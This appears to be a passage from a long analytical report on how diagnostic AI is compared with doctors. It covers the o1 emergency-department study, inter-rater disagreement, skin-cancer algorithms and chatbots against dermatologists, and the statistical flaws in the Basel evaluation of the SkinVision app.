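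Panthagani's other, more serious objection is that the study's measure could penalize emergency doctors for doing their job properly. They deliberately fill a short list of diagnoses with whatever could kill the patient, such as a heart attack, even when heartburn is more likely, so they might well have scored lower than the internists. She would rather know how often the AI misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar, but only on written cases. In 18 of them, o1 named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors.

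The doctors and o1 fairly received the same information, all of it collected and written by hospital staff. Even the first-stage record included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the later ones included the treating doctors' reasoning. By the admission stage, o1 was partly being scored on whether it could recognise a conclusion other doctors had already reached. Nobody tested it on what a patient might type at home. The sample also left out everyone the hospital sent home, and those patients are probably closer to a symptom checker's typical user.

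The reference standard is the strongest part of the study. Two senior doctors independently read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and settled their disagreements in person. The same two doctors then graded the lists without being told who had written them. To hide the source, the researchers used software to put every list into the same style, and they checked whether this worked by asking the graders to guess. The disguise was good but not perfect. Both graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of lists, but when the first grader did guess, the guess was right about nine times in ten.

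The study gives only average accuracy, and Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the Science Media Centre reaction that it has no analysis of where o1 fails. The model's errors could be concentrated among older patients or those who don't speak English. With 76 patients, each group would have been too small to tell.

### How often doctors disagree

In both studies, a doctor had to decide whether a diagnosis on a list was close enough to the correct one, and doctors don't always agree about that. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten doctors marked the same LLM answers to clinical questions, and pairs of doctors agreed 84% of the time on average. When two doctors mark an answer differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the doctors' average error rate must be at least 8%.

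Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose that two doctors each mark 90% of answers as correct, at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the remaining room for agreement the doctors used. If they actually agreed on 86%, it would be

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Something similar happened in the o1 study, where two doctors agreed on 86% of the model's proposed tests, but kappa was only 0.28 because they approved nearly all of them. Kappa for the German doctors was 0.61.

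Disagreement among doctors limits what "as good as a doctor" can mean. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines a large set of chatbot answers graded by doctors, and finds that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own checks, doctors agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them about as often. The AI grader matched the doctors in that sense, but it could still have been wrong in a large minority of cases, and perhaps in different ones from the doctors.

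The choice of grader can change a score by almost as much as the difference being measured. Buckley and colleagues had three leading LLMs grade the same answers to the six unpublished diagnostic cases. The average scores were 74%, 59% and 57%, a spread of 17 points. On those cases, o1 had outscored doctors by 20 points. Doctors grading these answers agreed with one another 67% of the time, compared with 95% for the management cases.

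Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, to imitate the doctors who had graded the earlier studies, and used it to regrade the emergency room lists. They now describe o1 as "on par with" the internists at each stage, whereas the 2024 paper reported that it outperformed them. PrecepTron learned from the original graders' scores, so its grades aren't independent of theirs. But with the same method, other doctors could grade a few dozen lists and have a model apply their standards to the rest. If emergency doctors did this, the results would show whether o1's lead depends on having internists as judges.

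## Comparing skin-diagnosis algorithms with dermatologists

Researchers studying skin cancer can avoid much of the argument over who decides the diagnosis, because a pathologist can examine the lesion under a microscope. Pathologists sometimes disagree, especially about early melanomas, but a biopsy is still a more reliable reference standard than a panel of doctors reading a transcript. Researchers can also easily show the same photograph to an algorithm and a dermatologist, and they have done this dozens of times. In most of these experiments, the algorithm did at least as well as the dermatologists.

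Dermatologists rarely diagnose from a photograph alone. In a 2020 study at Severance Hospital in Seoul, an algorithm performed as well as 44 dermatologists who saw only photographs, but worse than 65 physicians who had examined the patients.

### The early claims

Researchers were comparing skin-diagnosis algorithms with dermatologists well before modern neural networks. The earliest study included in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) is a 2002 study by Piccolo and colleagues. It used dermoscopy, in which the doctor views a lesion through a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface. The computer and an experienced dermatologist each caught 92% of the melanomas, but the computer also flagged 26% of the other lesions as melanoma, compared with 1% for the dermatologist.

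*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, published in *Nature* by Esteva and colleagues in 2017, drew wide attention. Their network, trained on about 127,000 images, sorted lesions into three broad groups with 72% accuracy, compared with 66% for dermatologists. With nine groups, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 54% for dermatologists. A year later, Haenssle and colleagues compared a network with 58 dermatologists on 100 dermoscopic images. When set to catch the same 86.6% of melanomas as the dermatologists, the network correctly identified 82.5% of the harmless moles as harmless, compared with 71.3% for the dermatologists. In 2019, Tschandl and colleagues compared 139 algorithms with 511 human readers and found that the algorithms averaged two more correct diagnoses per batch of 30 images.

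These results are good evidence that a network can read a picture of a lesion about as well as a dermatologist. The term "dermatologist-level" suggests the broader claim that a network can match a dermatologist who sees the patient in person.

### Two comparisons at one hospital

Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, tested an algorithm they had built earlier and left unchanged. They had trained it on 1.1 million image crops from another hospital and from websites, covering 178 skin conditions. It searches each photograph for possible lesions, finding about 13 per image, and scores each one for all 178 conditions. It then adds up the scores for five cancers, plus 20% of the scores for ulcers and for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. A spot that scores 30% for basal cell carcinoma, 15% for squamous cell carcinoma and 10% for actinic keratosis gets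 30 + 15 + 2 = 47, just above 46.87, the stricter of two cut-offs the team had set in earlier work.

The cases were 10,426 biopsied lesions from 2008 to 2019, with 40,331 photographs. They covered 43 disorders, and 1,222 of the lesions were malignant. The physician who requested each biopsy had examined the patient and listed the likely diagnoses in order. For the main comparison, the researchers counted a physician as flagging cancer if the first diagnosis listed was malignant.

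In the photograph test, 44 dermatologists each received 30 of 1,320 randomly chosen cases. They saw several photographs of each lesion, without any information about the patient, and chose from a list of 32 diagnoses.

| Cases | Who judged them | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | Algorithm | 66.9 | 87.4 |
| 1,320 | 44 dermatologists, photographs only | 65.8 | 85.7 |
| 10,426 | Algorithm | 62.7 | 90.0 |
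| 10,426 | 65 physicians who had examined the patients | 70.2 | 95.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant in the clinic comparison, but neither was in the photograph test. The algorithm's figures changed little between the two, while the doctors' changed a lot, mostly in specificity. In the clinic comparison, the algorithm flagged about 766 of the 1,222 cancers and raised about 920 false alarms. The doctors flagged about 858 of the cancers and raised about 405 false alarms. When the algorithm flagged a lesion, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 68% for the doctors.

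The algorithm still did worse than the physicians at a more lenient cut-off. Its sensitivity was 79.1% and its specificity was 76.9%, compared with 88.1% and 83.8% for the physicians, counting cancer anywhere among their first three diagnoses. The algorithm did better on one cancer at the strict cut-off, catching 70.9% of the 158 squamous cell carcinomas, while the physicians caught 65.8% with their first diagnosis.

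### What the photograph leaves out

The 1,320 cases in the photograph test also had a clinic diagnosis on file, so Han and colleagues could compare how often the examining physicians, the algorithm and the dermatologists reading the photographs named the exact condition. The examining physicians' first diagnosis was right in 68.1% of cases, compared with 49.5% for the algorithm and 37.7% for the dermatologists. The algorithm did better than the dermatologists even though it was choosing among 178 conditions and they had only 32.

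Missing information is the most likely explanation for most of that 30-point gap. Part of it may have other causes, because the two groups were different people and, as Han and colleagues point out, naming a lesion from pictures alone is an unfamiliar task for dermatologists.

Touch helps doctors identify some of the most common lesions in the study. Actinic keratoses feel rough, like sandpaper, and are often easier to feel than to see. A dermatofibroma, a harmless firm nodule, usually dimples when the doctor pinches it. Together these conditions made up more than 1,600 of the cases.

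The patient's history matters because lesions that look alike can behave very differently over months. A spot that has doubled in size since the spring is more worrying than an identical one that has been there for 20 years, especially if the patient has already had skin cancer. The rest of the skin shows what is normal for that person, so one irregular mole among fifty similar ones is less alarming than the same mole on its own. Background risk also affects the advice. Han and colleagues note that a doctor may warn a white patient about an atypical mole but only watch the same mole in an Asian patient, because melanoma is rarer in Asians.

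Written notes seem to recover only some of this. In Haenssle's 2018 experiment, dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9% and their specificity from 71.3% to 75.7% when they also received clinical information. In a later experiment with 96 dermatologists, close-up photographs and case details raised sensitivity from 83.8% to 90.6% and specificity from 77.6% to 82.4%. Both experiments used yes-or-no questions, so the gains can't be compared directly with the 30 points at Severance, and nobody has measured how much of the 30 came from touch, history or seeing the rest of the skin.

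### How the choice of cases affected the result

The Severance study included only lesions that a physician had decided to biopsy. Any melanoma that a physician mistook for a harmless mole and left alone is missing from the data, so 70.2% probably overstates the share of cancers the physicians recognised. However, they also biopsied the remaining 30%, so those cancers were found even though the physicians' first guess was wrong. A home user whose app wrongly reports a low risk has no biopsy to correct the error.

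Selecting biopsied lesions also makes the test harder, since doctors seldom biopsy something plainly harmless. It makes cancer much more common (12% of cases) than it would be among people photographing a mole at home.

Hospital staff took the photographs, usually with the lesion in the centre or marked with a ruler or pen. Han and colleagues say that the algorithm still needs testing on pictures taken by the public. It may do worse on those. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that algorithms performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone images.

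The researchers left out 66 cases with poor photographs and 750 in which they could not tell which lesion the physician had biopsied. The 750 included 497 epidermal cysts, which are lumps under the skin that can be hard to see in a picture, and 26 cancers. Restoring all 816 cases lowered the algorithm's area under the curve only slightly, from 0.863 to 0.861.

The clinic comparison also included 68 cancers of four kinds that the algorithm had not been trained on, among them Kaposi sarcoma and Merkel cell carcinoma, which the photograph test left out. The algorithm can't name these cancers, though it may still flag one that resembles a cancer it was trained on. Including them put the algorithm at a disadvantage, but that can't explain the whole result. Even if the algorithm missed all 68 and the physicians recognised them all, its sensitivity on the other 1,154 cancers would be 66.4%, compared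 with 68.5% for the physicians, and it would still have raised more than twice as many false alarms as they did.

Unfamiliar conditions reduce an algorithm's accuracy far more when it has to name the disease, because the right answer is not among its options. In a study by Combalia and colleagues that Salinas and colleagues tabulate, algorithms were right on 1% of images from categories missing from their training data, compared with 26% for 18 experts. Giving an algorithm a short list of possible answers can raise its accuracy, because the list rules out most of the mistakes it could make in a clinic. When Han and colleagues restricted their algorithm to the 32 conditions in the test, its top-3 accuracy overtook that of the physicians who had examined the patients.

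### What the 2024 meta-analysis pooled

Salinas and colleagues found 53 comparisons of algorithms with clinicians published up to August 2022, of which 50 were retrospective and three were prospective. They pooled 19 studies, all of which used dermoscopic images and a yes-or-no answer. Only one of the 19 was prospective. The Severance study is among the 53 but was not pooled because it used ordinary photographs.

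| Clinicians compared | Studies | Algorithms: sensitivity / specificity (%) | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 87.0 / 77.1 | 79.8 / 73.6 |
| Generalists | 5 | 92.5 / 66.5 | 64.6 / 72.8 |
| Less expert dermatologists | 14 | 85.4 / 78.5 | 76.4 / 67.1 |
| Expert dermatologists | 16 | 86.3 / 78.4 | 84.2 / 74.4 |

The algorithms outperformed expert dermatologists by a small but statistically significant margin, and Salinas and colleagues call the two "clinically comparable". The algorithms outperformed generalists by a much larger margin in sensitivity, but they also raised more false alarms than the generalists did.

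Several features of the studies probably helped the algorithms. In 39 of the 53, researchers tested the algorithm only on images held back from the collection used to train it, which are usually easier for it than images from another hospital. Only 18 studies included any clinical information about the patients. The same few public image collections also recur across studies, so 19 studies provide less independent evidence than they would if each had used different images. The meta-analysis is a much larger version of the photograph test at Severance and contains almost nothing comparable to the clinic result.

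### Prospective comparisons

The Severance pattern also appeared in patients enrolled as they arrived. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, a 2022 Korean study, tested a related algorithm. Salinas and colleagues report that dermatologists' first diagnosis was right in 61.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for the algorithm and 46.5% for trainees.

The most recent summary for melanoma is more favourable to algorithms. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 prospective dermoscopy studies with more than 2,500 participants. Algorithms averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists.

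This is weaker evidence than it looks that the algorithms match dermatologists. Nine of the studies measured dermatologists and five measured algorithms, so the two averages come largely from different patients. Four of the ten algorithm results come from a single product, DERM. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%, so their average is a poor guide to any one algorithm's performance.

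Three of the studies, by MacLellan, Menzies, Winkler and their colleagues, allow a direct comparison on the same lesions. Where a study tested two algorithms, the table gives the more sensitive one.

| Study | Melanomas / other lesions | Algorithm: sensitivity / specificity (%) | Dermatologists: sensitivity / specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan, 2021 | 59 / 150 | 88.1 / 78.8 | 96.6 / 29.3 |
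| Menzies, 2023 | 55 / 117 | 50.9 / 94.0 | 61.8 / 85.5 |
| Winkler, 2023 | 38 / 190 | 81.6 / 88.9 | 84.2 / 72.1 |

The dermatologists had higher sensitivity in all three studies, although Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues describe the sensitivities as comparable. Across the studies, the dermatologists caught 123 of the 152 melanomas and the algorithms caught 111. The algorithms raised about 60 false alarms among the other 457 lesions, and the dermatologists raised about 176. Whether fewer false alarms justify missing more melanomas depends on how many unnecessary biopsies patients would accept to avoid one missed melanoma, and most would probably accept many.

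Well over half of the dermatologists' false alarms come from MacLellan's study, which counted every recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma. To be safe, dermatologists remove many lesions they think are probably harmless. The algorithm flagged a lesion only when its melanoma score reached 0.5, so the study compared the dermatologists' cautious decisions about removal with the algorithm's best guess at a diagnosis.

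The studies are also small. In Winkler's study, the difference in sensitivity amounts to one melanoma out of 38. Even if the algorithm and the dermatologists disagreed about only five of the 38, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from the algorithm being 14 percentage points worse to 9 points better.

Menzies and colleagues also tested a second algorithm. The review's discussion gives its specificity as 98.3%, which an algorithm can reach by flagging almost no lesions, but doesn't give its sensitivity. That was probably the 16.4% at the bottom of the range, since 9 of the study's 55 melanomas is 16.4%.

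Other prospective studies have found the opposite balance. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes PROVE-AI, whose researchers chose a cut-off intended to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm caught 96.8% of the 95 melanomas but flagged 63% of the other lesions. In a study at eight German university hospitals, the algorithm was more sensitive than the dermatologists but less specific. Much of this contrast probably comes from the cut-off each team chose.

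### Experience and newer models

A large 2026 study by Anriot and colleagues gave 652 physicians the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image for each case. The set deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. According to the abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, the physicians named the right category in 65.9% of cases on average, while an older neural network did so in 56.7%. PanDerm, a newer model first trained on large collections of skin images, reached 72.2% from the dermoscopic image alone. It beat physicians with less than three years' experience, but those with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2%.

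A version of PanDerm that also received the ordinary photographs and patient details scored lower, at 66.3%, even though dermatologists rely on this information.

PanDerm did better at separating benign from malignant lesions. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for physicians, and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That specificity would have spared many people a biopsy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so PanDerm's sensitivity must have been about 70%, which means it missed roughly three in ten cancers. The expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

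### Chatbots that read skin images

General-purpose chatbots read skin images much better for some questions than for others. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, ChatGPT-5 had to recognise only psoriasis, a common disease, from photographs and was right 93.1% of the time. Three dermatologists shown the photographs were right every time.

Skin cancer is harder to diagnose. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2 images of 460 biopsied lesions, half of them malignant. It classified 56% correctly from dermoscopic images and 61% when it also had a close-up photograph, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Frederickson and colleagues conclude that the model performs below the range published for dermatologists.

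Hospital cases are messier than image collections. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, used 5,811 past consultations in which other clinicians had sent photographs to dermatologists. GPT-4.1's top three diagnoses included the dermatologist's in 24.7% of cases from the images alone and 38.9% with the referral notes. But even when the notes suggested no diagnosis, adding them made GPT-4.1 abandon about a third of the answers it had got right from the images. The model often gave the notes too much weight, whereas a dermatologist can discount a careless referral after looking at the patient.

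Photographs that patients take themselves are closest to a symptom checker's normal input. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with individual dermatologists on four measures of agreement with dermatologists. Gemini 3 Flash matched an individual dermatologist on the two strictest measures, but all three models scored lower on the two looser ones. Individual dermatologists scored only about 30% on the strict measures, so matching one is weak evidence that a model's diagnoses are right.

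These tests all used stored images, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Better models may well read images more accurately, but they will still lack any information that the image and the user's message leave out.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study would enrol patients consecutively and accept every kind of lesion the tool is meant to handle. All 11 studies in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients, but nine accepted only pigmented lesions or lesions that already looked suspicious. Those criteria may be reasonable for a device that dermatologists use on doubtful moles, but they are too narrow for an app that people will try on eczema, insect bites and warts.

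To compare how well dermatologists and an algorithm interpret information, a test should give both the same information. That can mean having dermatologists make a diagnosis without seeing the patient, as in the Severance photograph test, or giving the algorithm the history and examination findings as well. A developer who wants to claim that the tool can replace an appointment also needs a clinic comparison, in which dermatologists examine patients as usual and the tool gets only the information it would have in real use. The Severance study is informative because it included both comparisons, with patients from the same hospital.

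Researchers also need to check the lesions that nobody biopsies. Suppose a dermatologist looks at 1,000 lesions, biopsies 100 and finds 20 melanomas, but misses two more among the other 900. An algorithm flags 18 of the 20 and both of the missed ones, so each has caught 20 of 22. If the researchers assume that every lesion without a biopsy is benign, the dermatologist scores 20 out of 20 and the algorithm 18 out of 20, with two false alarms for the melanomas that only it caught. Removing all 1,000 lesions would show which were melanomas, but would leave hundreds of unnecessary scars. It is more practical to re-examine the unbiopsied lesions some months later, or to search patients' later records for a cancer diagnosis.

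The comparison group should be whoever the tool would replace or assist. An algorithm that performs worse than a dermatologist with 15 years' experience might still help a family doctor, whose sensitivity in the pooled studies was about 20 percentage points lower than an expert's. For an app used at home, the alternative may be no clinician at all. Frederickson and colleagues cite an average wait of 50 days for a first dermatology appointment in the United States, and Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of the public mistook about half of malignant lesions for benign ones.

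## Testing skin apps beside other devices and counting false alarms

In 2021, researchers in Basel assessed 1,204 moles and other pigmented spots with SkinVision, a phone app that rates the risk of skin cancer from a photograph. Two hospital imaging systems and dermatologists assessed the same spots. The app rated 224 spots high-risk, the imaging systems 47 and 39, and the dermatologists nine.

Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, conclude that the app, SkinVision, is less reliable than advertised and may harm users. It did raise far more false alarms than the dermatologists, but its advertised accuracy implies about that many. The study's most damaging figure, a sensitivity of 41.3%, is also not the share of melanomas the app caught.

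### Four assessments of every lesion

All 114 patients were at high risk of melanoma. Fifty-nine had already had it, and the other 55 had risk factors such as 100 or more moles or a strong family history. The team excluded people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of the scale's six types.

One of seven dermatologists, four of whom had less than two years' experience, first examined each patient with a dermatoscope. Staff then used the SkinVision app on every pigmented lesion at least 3 mm across and on any smaller one that looked suspicious. The app, then classed as a low-risk device that its maker could certify itself, rates lesions as low, medium or high risk. The researchers counted only high-risk ratings as flags.

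The two imaging systems photograph the whole body. FotoFinder takes 20 pictures, and Vectra combines 92 into a 3D model. Both then score individual lesions from dermoscopic close-ups, while the app had only an ordinary photograph. Finally, the dermatologists looked again, knowing the two systems' scores but not the app's. They changed their minds about three lesions, which all turned out to be benign.

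The team biopsied 61 lesions and found six melanomas.

| | Lesions flagged, of 1,204 | Melanomas caught, of 6 | Other biopsied lesions cleared, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinVision | 224 | 5 | 33 (60.0%) |
| FotoFinder | 47 | 5 | 22 (40.0%) |
| Vectra | 39 | 5 | 35 (63.6%) |
| Dermatologists | 9 | 5 | 51 (92.7%) |

Each of the three devices missed a different melanoma. The app flagged 25 times as many lesions as the dermatologists. (The paper says 27 times, apparently because it divided rounded percentages.)

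### The advertised accuracy

SkinVision advertised a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%, rounded from the 95.1% and 78.3% reported in *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions*, a retrospective study by Udrea and colleagues (2020). The lead author worked for the company. According to DigitalHealth.London's *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer*, the researchers measured sensitivity on 285 biopsy-confirmed cancers and specificity on a separate set of 6,000 cases from the app's users. A test like this can easily make an app look more accurate than it is, because confirmed cancers tend to look like cancer, most lesions that users photograph are plainly harmless, and the odd-looking moles in between may be scarce in both sets.

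| Test | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| Basel, against biopsy (61 lesions) | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| Basel, against the dermatologist and both imaging systems (1,204 lesions) | 41.3 | 82.9 |

The two Basel specificities fall on either side of the advertised one because they were measured on different lesions. The team biopsied lesions that a dermatologist or an imaging system flagged as suspicious, so these were hard cases, and the app's specificity on them was 60.0%. It was 82.9% on lesions that the dermatologist and both systems rated harmless.

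The advertised figures also cover any skin cancer or precancer, while the Basel study counted only melanoma. The 55 other biopsied lesions included pigmented basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. If the app flagged a basal cell carcinoma, the study counted it as a false alarm, although the user would have been right to see a doctor.

### False alarms when melanoma is rare

The table shows how much the positive predictive value changes with the rate of melanoma. It applies the advertised figures to two groups of 1,000 lesions, on the assumption that those figures hold for melanoma.

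| | 5 melanomas | 200 melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 0.951 × 5 = 4.8 | 0.951 × 200 = 190 |
| False alarms | 0.217 × 995 = 216 | 0.217 × 800 = 174 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.8 / 221 = 2.2% | 190 / 364 = 52% |

The first group resembles Basel, where biopsies found six melanomas among 1,204 lesions. The advertised figures imply about 266 flags there, and the app raised 224. Five of those flags, or 2.2%, were for known melanomas, which matches the predicted share. A specificity of 78% produces many false alarms when almost every mole is harmless, so the false alarms in Basel are not evidence that the company overstated the app's specificity.

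Even with perfect sensitivity, the predictive value in the first group would rise only to 2.3%. Specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for half the alarms to be correct. The dermatologists in Basel reached 99.7%, assuming the biopsies found every melanoma.

False alarms also accumulate when someone checks several moles. If each harmless mole has an independent 21.7% chance of a high-risk rating, a person who photographs ten of them has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. Most home users probably photograph only the one or two spots that worry them, so they would get fewer alarms, and a larger share of their spots would be cancerous than in Basel. That share should be higher still among lesions that patients show a doctor. ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen* reports that nearly 3,000 Dutch GPs can now use SkinVision's check within their records software,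 so the same algorithm may have quite different predictive values in GP practices and at home.

Low-risk ratings, by contrast, are more reliable when melanoma is rare. In the group with five melanomas, about one low-risk rating in 3,200 would be wrong. That low error rate partly reflects how rare melanoma is, since even an app that called everything low-risk would be wrong only once in 200.

A false alarm from the app leads to an appointment, where a doctor decides whether to operate. Jahn and colleagues overlook this step when they estimate that following the app could mean 259 excisions for each melanoma found. They get this figure by multiplying a published average for clinicians, 9.6 excisions per melanoma, by 27. Their own counts give 224 flagged lesions for 5 melanomas, or about 45 per melanoma. A dermatologist would clear most of those without surgery, though 45 appointments per melanoma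 is still a heavy burden on a clinic with a waiting list.

The study can't show how people react to a false alarm. The researchers withheld the app's ratings from patients because so many were false positives. The 49 of 114 patients who called the app trustworthy had not seen its results.

### Six melanomas and 61 biopsies

The app and the dermatologists each caught five of the six melanomas in the Basel study, so the results don't show that the dermatologists were better at finding melanoma. With so few cases, one more or one fewer detection changes the sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for five out of six runs from 36% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to confirm or refute the advertised sensitivity of 95.1%.

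The choice of lesions for biopsy causes a different problem, verification bias, which arises when the chance of getting the definitive test depends on the results of the tests being compared. In Basel, a lesion qualified for biopsy if the dermatologist, FotoFinder or Vectra found it suspicious. The app's rating did not count. The team biopsied all nine lesions that the dermatologists had flagged, but only 27 of the 224 that the app had flagged.

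The dermatologist and both systems had cleared 193 of the other 197. If two of those 193 were melanomas, the app caught seven of eight melanomas and the dermatologists caught five. If the two were among the 936 lesions that nobody flagged, the app and the dermatologists each caught five of eight. Undetected melanomas could therefore raise or lower the app's sensitivity, but could only lower the dermatologists'.

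There were probably few such melanomas, because a dermatologist and two systems that used dermoscopic images had all classified these lesions as harmless. But nobody checked, although most of the patients were due back for routine screening within a year.

### Rivals as part of the reference standard

Incorporation bias arises when a test being compared also helps decide the correct answer. To use all 1,204 lesions, Jahn and colleagues counted a lesion as benign if the dermatologist, FotoFinder and Vectra had all cleared it. Under that definition, none of the three could raise a false alarm, so each would have a specificity of 100%. The app had no part in the decision, and 193 of its flags counted as false alarms.

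The sensitivity figures treat the 75 lesions that at least one of the three had flagged as the "true" cases. The app flagged 31 of them, so its sensitivity was 41.3%. But biopsies had shown that 55 of the 75 were not melanoma, and another 14 never had a biopsy. An app that flagged only the six known melanomas would have scored 6 out of 75, or 8%. The dermatologists flagged nine of the 75, which gives them a sensitivity of 12%.

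The 41.3% therefore measures how often the app flagged a lesion that at least one of the other devices had also flagged as suspicious, and most of those devices' flags were false alarms. The paper's abstract gives the app's sensitivity as "41.3–83.3%", as if both figures estimated the same thing, but only the 83.3% concerns melanoma.

### SkinVision's later results

Other studies have put the app's sensitivity for skin cancer at between 83% and 90%, but its specificity is harder to establish. In 2020, Sangers, Reeder and colleagues tested it on patients with at least one suspicious lesion (*Validation of a market approved artificial intelligence mobile health app*, 2022). SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* lists the results, from 785 lesions, as 86.9% sensitivity and 80.1% specificity. However, *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor and colleagues,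 2023) gives a range of 70–78% for specificity in the app's validation studies, and Jahn and colleagues cite 32.9% for the biopsied lesions in the 2020 test. The company's specificity figure probably covers only lesions that already looked harmless.

More recently, University Hospital Ghent found that SkinVision's app had a sensitivity of 83%, using data from 2021 to 2023. SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* calls this "a solid result" but objects that the patients were high-risk, that staff photographed hairy skin, for which the app is unsuitable, and that they mostly used one type of phone. It also says newer versions reach about 90%. The objection about hair is reasonable if the app rejects such photographs. The response doesn't give the specificity of the tested version or the newer ones.

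SkinVision now claims 91–96% sensitivity and 89% specificity, without naming a study. At that specificity, false alarms among the 1,000 lesions with five melanomas would fall from 216 to 109. Dermatologists also review some of the app's assessments, a step the Basel study did not test. In the study by Smak Gregoor and colleagues, dermatologists checked every picture. The company now says they review high-risk and uncertain cases. This can remove false alarms but can't catch a cancer that the algorithm has confidently rated low-risk.

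The company also stresses that the app is a screening tool and does not diagnose, but users may still act on a reassuring result. In *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, 50 patients at GP practices tried a skin cancer app, and only 22 were able to use it without help. Of the 28 whose benign lesion the app correctly rated low-risk, 15 said they would cancel their GP visit. That saves appointments when the rating is right, but someone whose melanoma the app missed could also cancel.

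### Popular apps on different skin tones

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) avoided the verification problem by using only biopsied lesions. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and three paid skin apps 102 images from a Stanford database. Half of the images showed cancers, and 34 came from each of three groups of skin types. The apps named the correct disease in 22% of cases. The table shows how well they separated cancers from benign lesions.

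| Sensitivity / specificity (%) | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 / 88 | 71 / 76 | 53 / 76 |
| Rash Detector | 18 / 100 | 47 / 71 | 35 / 76 |
| Rash ID | 47 / 65 | 53 / 65 | 29 / 65 |
| Skin Scanner | 53 / 65 | 53 / 59 | 47 / 59 |
| All four | 43 / 79 | 56 / 68 | 41 / 69 |

(The paper prints Rash Detector's specificity for types I–II as 0.100, but its totals show that this should be 1.00.)

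The apps did badly on every skin tone. Skin Scanner, which had a user rating of 4.1 stars, flagged 51% of the cancers and 39% of the benign lesions, so its warnings did little to distinguish between them. One image showed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on dark skin. Three of the apps, including ChatGPT, labelled it discolouration left by inflammation, and the fourth labelled it a bruise.

It is less clear whether the apps did worse on darker skin. They named the right disease in 25.0% of answers for skin types I–II, 22.1% for III–IV and 18.4% for V–VI, which is consistent with a bias against dark skin, but sensitivity was highest in the middle group. Each sensitivity figure for a single app is based on 17 cancers, so one cancer changes it by about six points. Shah and Agarwal cite stronger evidence from Daneshjou and colleagues, who tested three older algorithms on the same database. All three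 had a smaller area under the curve for types V–VI than for types I–II, and one fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. SkinVision lists a study to collect data on types IV–VI as "planned".

The paper also reports an average positive predictive value of 67%, although its counts give 63%. Either figure applies only to a collection in which half the images show cancer. If five of 1,000 lesions were cancerous, the four apps would on average catch about two and raise 278 false alarms, a positive predictive value below 1%.

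GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared in January 2026, so its result is weak evidence about current chatbots. The problem with dedicated apps seems to persist. Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026) reported in December that none of the ten AI skin cancer apps in a test met the benchmarks for accuracy.

### Aysa and Tibot in the clinic

Apps that cover all kinds of skin disease can score much higher overall, because most patients have something other than cancer. In *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis*, Marri, Albadri and colleagues (2024) tested Aysa on 700 patients at a dermatology clinic in Vijayapura, India, all with skin types III–V. Staff photographed the skin, answered the app's questions and compared its eight suggestions with the dermatologists' diagnosis. The first suggestion was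 right in 71% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was among the eight in 95.1%.

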